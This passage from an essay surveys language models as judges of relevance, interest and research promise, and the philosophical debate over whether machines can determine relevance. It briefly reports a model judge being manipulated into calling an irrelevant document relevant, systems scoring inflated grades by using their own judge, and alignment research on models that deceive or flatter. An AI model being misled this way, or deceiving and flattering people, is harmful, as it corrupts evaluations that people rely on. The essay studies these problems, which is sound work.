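Judging search results is a narrower task, because the user's query sets the goal. To test a search engine, researchers traditionally pay people to judge which documents are relevant to each query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli et al., 2023) examined how far language models could take over this work. GPT-3.5's judgements ranked a set of search systems in nearly the same order as human judgements did, but the paper still argued against dropping human assessors, mainly because search systems exist to serve people's needs.

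A 2024 study by Upadhyay and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. It used the results of a search competition at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, and compared human judgements with those of UMBRELA, an automatic assessor based on a language model. The two orderings of 75 systems had Kendall's *τ* of 0.89. Ignoring ties, this measure is

*τ* = 1 − 2*d*

where *d* is the share of pairs of systems that the two orderings rank oppositely. A value of 0.89 therefore means that the assessors disagreed about 5 or 6 pairs in every 100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic judgements could replace fully manual ones.

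*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) objected that very weak systems, which are easy to tell apart, inflate the overall figure. Among the best 20 systems, *τ* was only 0.51, so the two assessors disagreed about roughly a quarter of the pairs. Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and the automatic judgements were least reliable for that comparison. However, human assessors would also disagree more about systems of similar quality, and people had judged only 27 of the queries, so chance may account for some of the drop.

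Their second objection is that developers can build the automatic assessor into the system it is supposed to judge. A Waterloo team's entry, which used language-model judgements to order its results, came fifth under automatic assessment but 28th under human assessment. Clarke and Dietz then simulated a competition in which every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results.

| Systems compared | *τ* with the original results | *τ* after reordering with UMBRELA |
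|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five, *τ* fell to −0.40, so the two assessors ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as the judge, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges.

The same simulation also showed that reordering the systems' results by UMBRELA's judgements consistently improved them according to the human judges, so UMBRELA's judgements contained information about relevance. Clarke and Dietz accept this, but argue that a model's relevance judgement is just another ranking method, and that only people carrying out a task can determine whether information is useful to them. Hired human assessors often judge other people's queries, so they too have to guess the searcher's needs, which remain the standard for both assessors and models.

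Later evidence is mixed. Clarke and Dietz cite a study by Balog and colleagues that found language-model judges were clearly biased towards search systems built on language models. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reviews one study in which models agreed strongly with trained assessors and generally did better than crowdsourced workers, and another in which researchers misled a model into rating an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant". It also describes a compromise that uses a few human judgements to estimate how reliable each automatic judgement is, and sends the uncertain cases to people.

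### Language models as judges of interest

An agent that chooses its own tasks has no equivalent of a search query to specify what it should look for. *OMNI* combines a reward for learning progress with a language model that screens out trivial tasks, on the premise that the language model has learned from human text what people find interesting.

Suppose an agent in a survival game has learned to collect one piece of wood. Its learning progress is 0.4 for collecting two pieces, 0.3 for making a wooden pickaxe and 0 for making a diamond one, which is still far too hard. An agent guided by learning progress alone would practise collecting two pieces of wood 57% of the time. If the language model, given a list of what the agent can already do, classed that task as boring, the system would multiply the task's score by 0.001, and the agent would spend almost all its time on the wooden pickaxe.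 In experiments of this kind, *OMNI* outperformed both choosing tasks at random and using learning progress alone.

In *OMNI* the language model chooses among given tasks, but in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) it also invents the tasks and writes the code for their simulated worlds. For each new task, the system retrieves the most similar ones from its archive, and a language model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The design imitates how researchers check the literature before publishing an idea. The prompt explains "interesting" with words such as novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile.

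Both systems draw on human judgement, and *OMNI*'s full title refers to "models of human notions of interestingness". They show that a model can apply those notions to tasks that nobody has rated. People therefore don't have to define interest, which *OMNI* describes as very hard, but the preferences still come from the people who wrote the training text.

*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared models' ratings of how interesting mathematical problems are with ratings from crowdsourced participants and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting. But most did not reproduce the spread of opinion among people, and the reasons they selected for finding a problem interesting correlated only weakly with people's reasons.

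### Predicting which research ideas will work

Comparing a model's judgement with human opinion cannot show that the model's is better, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. Experimental results provide an independent check. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested predictions of which of two research ideas from published papers would score better on a given set of benchmarks. Its system combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers.

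On 45 difficult pairs of ideas about language processing, the system chose correctly 29 times (64.4%). Groups of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction, were right 22 times (48.9%), about the same as chance. The system was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% of a set of unpublished ideas. Leading models of the time did no better than chance without the special training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models, with 8 billion weights, can beat much larger ones at this task after fine-tuning.

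These systems learned from the results of past experiments, which can contain patterns that experts overlook. They cannot simply have copied the judgement of the experts they beat. The lead over the experts rests on only seven of 45 pairs, though the larger test supports the claim that the system can predict results. People had already chosen the benchmarks in all these tests, so the system predicted which method would reach a given goal and did not judge whether the goal was worth reaching.

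### Choosing what to propose

Models have more freedom when they write the proposals themselves. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new work. They then compared over 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers researchers in those areas published in 2026.

They divided each idea into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model judged which parts matched. Rare matches counted for more, with a weight of

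*w* = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of human papers whose part matches at least one similar human paper. If half the papers match on the problem and one in 16 on the plan, the weights are 1 and 4. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers reach when compared with one another.

On average, the agents scored about 26% of the human level for the papers they cited and 18% for the ideas they proposed. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. When agents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose freely within machine learning systems, their ideas were also repetitive, with a diversity score of 16.9 compared with 85.0 for the human papers. Assigning topics and letting the agents read each other's proposals raised the diversity score to 53.3, but their match with human ideas rose only from 1.4 to 2.3, compared with a human level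 of 13.6.

A low match could mean that the agents had found good directions that people had missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals below the papers, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. The ratings are evidence against that explanation, but they are not conclusive, because reviewers may share their research community's blind spots and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. The human authors also had an advantage, since they could read work that appeared during 2026.

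*rTaste* (2026) asked agents to propose five inexpensive experiments that could test an idea at an early stage. For the four larger models, about three of the five met the benchmark's standard, compared with about one for the two smaller models. The agents were less good at judging their own proposals. Their forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but the study found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the one it wrote first.

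### When an agent's first ideas fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed agents through whole projects. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting changes in tabular data that make a model unreliable. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running the model and further funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for a leading conference.

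The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1. The reviewer of the personas paper objected that the agent seemed to have picked the traits by hand, had used a small and poorly justified training set, and had not explained why its comparison mattered. In the other paper, the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that the model contained no useful signal, which the reviewer called a huge leap. Both reviewers found the papers so dense that they struggled to tell what was important.

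Both reviewers praised the agents' literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents had trouble deciding which results deserved more effort. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent abandoned all its initial hypotheses within 14 hours on the basis of small tests. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

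Automated reviews had pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later considered most serious, including the hand-picked examples. But the reviews listed these flaws among many minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and they responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They had the relevant information but failed to rank it by importance. NoisyBench's models failed in a similar way when a text merely resembled evidence.

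Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found and used real data that had changed over time or between settings. Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves and were coauthors of the study. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Even so, the agents never rated the papers good enough in their own reviews.

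### Agents with a fixed target

Agents did much better when people had defined success in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in smaller models. In each run, the agents proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes per attempt and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

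Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from the scores of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, and they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, "direction" here means a first method to try, because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the ten failures, the benchmarks and the way of combining the scores. They also state that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark,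 as may happen with new or rare failures.

The agents' choice of methods also drew heavily on existing research. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a well-known paper. In one comparison, removing the initial literature review lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, though each condition had only one run. The human-led and agent-led runs both included that review, so their similar results do not show that the agents could do without human ideas.

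### Who sets research priorities at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use such agents. By mid-August 2026, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to expand, pause or release a system.

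The company sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a very small share, while writing code was the largest category in January and grew further by August. This measure probably understates the influence of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. Agents could also influence priorities indirectly by choosing which results to report.

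More direct evidence is that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI measured this itself, using an automated classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded. The measurements show how the company currently divides work between people and agents, not what its agents would choose to study without being given a task.

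## The argument that only living things can determine relevance

Some philosophers and biologists argue that AI systems will never determine relevance by themselves, because only living things have purposes of their own. The argument grew out of the frame problem, a technical difficulty in early AI research.

### From a logical puzzle to a general problem

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their difficulty with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

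One could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but *M* actions and *N* properties would need almost *M* × *N* such rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000. Researchers instead wanted a single default that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this default because it never lets a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion. But if the object turns out to have landed in a pot of yellow paint, the conclusion that it is still blue must be withdrawn. Researchers have since developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and according to the Encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

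Philosophers saw a wider problem behind it. In 1984, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving irrelevant ones, such as that the walls will not change colour. The next robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still going through thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore them one by one.

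What counts as relevant also changes with the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no fact can be ruled out as irrelevant in advance, because anything might turn out to bear on anything else. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first suspect that those are the words to search for.

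One reply is that people use shortcuts and make mistakes, so a robot should be allowed to as well. Fodor answered that the robot would still need a way to separate what to consider from what to leave out.

### Dreyfus on being involved in a situation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules about relevance lead to an infinite regress. To know that a teapot matters, a robot must recognise that it is in a tea-making situation. To do that, it must pick out identifying features, such as a boiling kettle or a waiting guest. Picking out those features requires a rule for a broader situation, and so on.

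In Dreyfus's view, people avoid the regress because they are already involved in a situation and don't have to identify it from a list of neutral facts. Someone who wants tea and has made it hundreds of times sees the kettle as something to fill, because their body, skills and concerns have already shaped what stands out. Rodney Brooks built robots that had no detailed internal description of the world, but Dreyfus thought they avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant.

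Neural networks avoid part of the difficulty. A transformer weighs each word according to the other words present, rather than checking a database of sentences one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the frame problem's philosophical significance to the assumption that thinking consists of computation over explicit representations, an assumption many philosophers now reject. But it also cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010), who argue that the problem can arise for networks too. The NoisyBench results are consistent with this. The models did not get lost in endless deduction, but they often mistook a text on the right subject for evidence.

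### The argument from self-maintenance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend this line of thought from people to all organisms, including bacteria. Relevance realization is their term for turning an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem by picking out what matters in it. Their argument has four steps:

1. What is relevant to an agent depends on the agent's own goals.
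2. Such goals arise in systems that must keep producing themselves to avoid dying.
3. An algorithm works inside a problem that someone else has defined, for a purpose that comes from outside.
4. An algorithm therefore never meets the problem of relevance, and so cannot solve it.

Relevance seems to depend on a goal. In the information bottleneck example, which parts of the hospital recording were relevant depended on what the hospital wanted to predict. But the goal may not have to be the agent's own. A lawyer who doesn't care who wins a case can still find the documents that matter to the client. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the lawyer has taken on the client's goal for reasons of her own, such as earning a living. Those reasons explain why she does the work, but they don't change which documents bear on the case.

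A living cell maintains itself by making its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins, which fold into working shapes only because the cell keeps its interior in the right condition. That condition depends on a membrane that controls what enters and leaves, and metabolism also makes the membrane. Jaeger and colleagues call this mutual dependence organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it does not make its own parts.

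Closure gives the cell a standard of good and bad, because some events help it continue and others threaten it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin is therefore acting on its own behalf. Jaeger and colleagues add that motivation comes from being fragile and mortal, because a system that cannot be damaged has no reason to act.

This is a reasonable account of how an organism could have at least one goal, which is what Jaeger and colleagues claim to have shown at this stage. It does not show that only organisms can have goals. Jaeger and colleagues name several opponents, including Daniel McShea, who explains goal-directedness by a kind of regulation that machines can also have, and Michael Levin and Josh Bongard, who see no sharp boundary between living and non-living systems.

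Fragility alone does not produce good judgement. Dennett's robot needed its battery to keep running, but this need did not help it notice the bomb. Jaeger and colleagues would agree, since they also require an agent to anticipate the results of its actions. A bacterium does this through inherited responses that worked for its ancestors.

Jaeger and colleagues use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, the possible situations and moves are known in advance. In a large world, information is scarce and ambiguous, and an agent must work out what its problem is before trying to solve it. They argue that algorithms exist only in small worlds, because people supply the terms in which an algorithm represents everything.

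A companion article, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), applies this reasoning to language models. Jaeger argues that learning without labels only makes the external goal less obvious, because people still gave the model the task of finding patterns in text in order to continue it. People did set every training objective described so far, but a fixed objective does not make every problem the model encounters well defined. For example, a model trained to predict the next token may have to identify the useful facts in a confused set of notes about a patient, though its loss does not define what is wrong with that patient. Jaeger answers that any pattern the model finds was already in the data. The same could be said of a doctor who notices a pattern in a patient's records, so this does not by itself distinguish finding relevance from imitating it.

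Jaeger and colleagues claim that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. Whether this is true therefore depends on what relevance means. If it means how much something bears on a given goal, an algorithm can encounter the problem and solve it well or badly. If it means that something matters to the system itself, where the goal came from is crucial, and the argument is much stronger. It is then closer to an argument about importance, in particular about whether a system can have a stake in which goals it pursues.

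### Whether relevance can be formalised

Jaeger and colleagues also claim that no set of exact rules can completely capture how organisms determine relevance. This claim is separate from the argument about goals. Someone could think that only organisms have goals but that exact rules describe how they pursue them, or that machines can have goals even though no exact rules fully capture relevance.

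Proponents argue that nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter in an open situation, and that the features that matter in different situations share no essential property on which to base a general rule. In their view, an agent that used optimisation to find the relevant features would first have to decide where to search, which is another problem of relevance. They also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computation can completely describe a system whose parts all produce one another.

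A complete list is impossible, which is a serious objection to systems that need one, such as Dennett's robots. A learned function doesn't need one, since an attention layer can compute weights for a combination of words that nobody has written before, although the weights aren't guaranteed to be good.

The regress also stops if an agent starts with a way of framing situations that it did not have to work out. The bacterium starts with responses that natural selection built in, and a trained network starts with the weights it got from training. Jaeger and colleagues would object that people designed the training, but that objection is about where the framing came from, not whether rules can express it.

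They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They ask whether, if mathematics cannot be formalised, it is surprising that the world cannot be either. The comparison is only an analogy, because a theorem about what a formal system can prove does not establish a limit on how well a program can choose what to attend to.

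Rosen's argument is also disputed. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed his kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation. They concluded that computers can in principle simulate it, though they allowed that closure might not capture everything important about living systems.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can approximate relevance realization, and claim only that the approximation will always leave something out. A weather model also leaves things out, yet it can forecast rain. Their claim would therefore limit AI in practice only if the omitted part often determined what matters, and the argument from incompleteness does not show how often it does.

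### Goals from evolution and goals from designers

Organisms did not choose their basic goals either. A bacterium prefers sugar to poison because its ancestors survived by responding to the two differently, and it inherited those responses. Jaeger and colleagues describe these inherited responses as evolved automatisms and count them as a basic form of relevance realization. If a goal produced by natural selection can still be an organism's own, then a machine's goal is not external merely because training produced it. Singh, Lewis and Barto, whose simulations of evolved rewards were described earlier, treat the two cases in the same mathematical terms.

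Jaeger anticipates part of this reply, writing that an organism keeps itself alive and "nobody told it to do so". Evolution has no intentions, whereas a programmer gives an algorithm instructions for the benefit of a person or an organisation. This difference is real, but it concerns whether the process that produced the goal had a purpose. Either kind of goal could lead to good or poor judgements.

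A better answer for Jaeger and colleagues would be that a goal's history matters less than whether the system's existence depends on pursuing it. A cell that stops maintaining itself soon ceases to be a cell, so its goal is part of what it is. A language model's weights stay the same even if it answers badly or nobody uses it.

That answer also makes the boundary between living things and machines less firm. Engineers could build a robot that has to find its own power and replace its own worn parts. Jaeger and colleagues would probably object that such a robot still does not produce itself in the way a cell does. But that objection would concern how today's machines are organised, and would leave open whether a future artificial system could qualify. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

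Self-preservation also does not explain everything organisms do. Some animals sacrifice themselves, and Jaeger explains most of these cases by the benefit to their offspring or other relatives. That explanation relies on natural selection over generations, not on the individual animal's effort to stay alive. Human goals such as rescuing a stranger at the risk of one's own life, or spending a lifetime studying prime numbers, are even harder to explain by self-preservation.

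For many practical purposes, it may not matter whether a system has goals of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor's and Dreyfus's objections don't apply to researchers who only want to build better and more useful programs. A hospital that wants fewer false alarms needs a system that picks out the right signals, whether or not it cares about patients. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks, but still claims that they cannot adjust their own goals or handle situations in which nobody has defined the task.

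### Active inference as a middle way

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, agree that an agent needs values and goals of its own, but they look for a way to build such an agent without a metabolism. They propose sensorimotor autonomy, in which patterns of perceiving and acting sustain themselves. For example, walking the same route every morning strengthens the habit of walking it, and the habit fades if the walker stops. Events can then be good or bad for the pattern, much as food and poison are good or bad for a cell.

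Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that active inference, which is based on the free-energy principle, could describe such agents mathematically. They distinguish two kinds of active inference. In "mere" active inference, a system cannot actively change its relation to its surroundings. For example, two pendulums that synchronise can be described as inferring each other's movements, but that is all they can do. In adaptive active inference, an agent chooses actions by their expected free energy, a measure of how well it expects their results to fit its preferences and reduce its uncertainty. Their example is a simulation in which an artificial bacterium learned to swim towards food.

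A small calculation shows what the mathematics provides. If observations leave no doubt about the state of the world, a standard version of the expected free energy of an action *a* is

*G*(*a*) = Σₒ *q*(*o*|*a*) ln [*q*(*o*|*a*) / *p*(*o*)]

where *q*(*o*|*a*) is the probability of observing *o* after the action, and *p*(*o*) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to *o*. Suppose swimming up a gradient leads to food 80% of the time and swimming down does so 20% of the time. If the agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.9, *G* is about 0.04 for swimming up and 1.36 for swimming down, so it swims up. If they give food a probability of 0.1, the two values swap and it swims down.

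The formula turns preferences into actions but does not supply them. A forum comment on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* likewise describes the algorithm as taking a goal in the form of a probability distribution over future observations. The usual answer to the dark-room objection also builds the preference into the model. For Kiverstein and colleagues, the norms should come from the agent's own history of interaction, so a full solution would have to show how that history produces *p*.

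Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two objections to using the free-energy principle for this. One is that organisms develop in open-ended ways, for example through metamorphosis or by learning a new skill, while a system that returns to a steady state forgets its history. The other is that the mathematics assumes agent and environment interact symmetrically, whereas a living agent actively regulates the interaction. They reply that some systems keep moving between temporary patterns without settling into any, and that adaptive active inference may be able to model these. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built such models yet. *Laying down a forking path* (2022) is less optimistic, and argues that clearing up misinterpretations will not by itself resolve the deeper tensions between the two approaches.

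Jaeger and colleagues raise a different problem for theories based on prediction. An agent can learn to trust the signals that reduce its errors, but it must already have a set of signals to monitor, and these theories do not explain how it came to have that set rather than another. The criticism is fair, but their own explanation for the bacterium is again natural selection, and designers or an outer search could supply a machine's signals in the same way.

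*What active inference still can't do* (2025) finds that neither a recent account that claims to solve the problem of relevance with active inference nor earlier attempts explain it adequately. *Framing the Predictive Mind* leaves open whether minimising prediction error can explain all intelligent behaviour, including the skills that Dreyfus emphasised. But the 2025 paper also finds that no other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem. If nobody can yet explain how people determine relevance, it is hard to prove that machines could never determine it.

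### Asking language models about the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to turn the debate into a benchmark. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, a building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path near a café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

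Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models, one of which was a compressed version of another. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, each worth up to 10 points. Only one criterion concerned the selection of relevant information. The others included logical consistency, adaptability and clarity. The table shows the average scores of the four commercial models.

| Model | Total (out of 60) | Selecting relevant information (out of 10) |
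|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 7.4 |

The best openly available model, Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and several small models scored 10 or less. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Phi-3 gave the same answer in all five trials, so they provide no more information than a single trial.

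The grading is a serious weakness. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which it ranked second. Oka replaced the models' names with numbers, but a model might still favour answers written in its own style. No people rated the answers, and Oka acknowledges that the scores need checking against human judgement. The prompt also gives no map, so nobody can tell whether the unsafe building is near the route. A model can therefore earn points for a sensible explanation, but the test cannot establish whether it found the best way to the library.

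The high scores are still evidence that some models can sort the items in a short list by how relevant they are to a stated goal, and revise their answer when the facts change. Early logic-based systems would have needed someone to write out the connection between a closed path and a walk to the library. The models were not entirely reliable even at this task. According to GPT-4o's comments on its own answers, the answers varied in whether they took account of flashing windows in a distant building.

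However, the prompt removes much of what makes the frame problem hard. It gives the destination and only ten facts about a city, and it states that some of those facts are irrelevant. Dennett's first robot failed because nothing prompted it to consider the bomb. A closer test would leave the important fact somewhere in the agent's surroundings and see whether the agent acted on it without being asked. The experiments by Engländer, Althammer and colleagues were closer to this, and their agents often saw a complete solution without using it.

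Neither kind of test can settle the dispute about goals, because people supplied the task in both. An agent that picked its own destination would not settle it either, since its preference might have come from training. Jaeger and colleagues would classify its success as imitation, however good its choices were, because they judge a system by how it is organised rather than by what it does.
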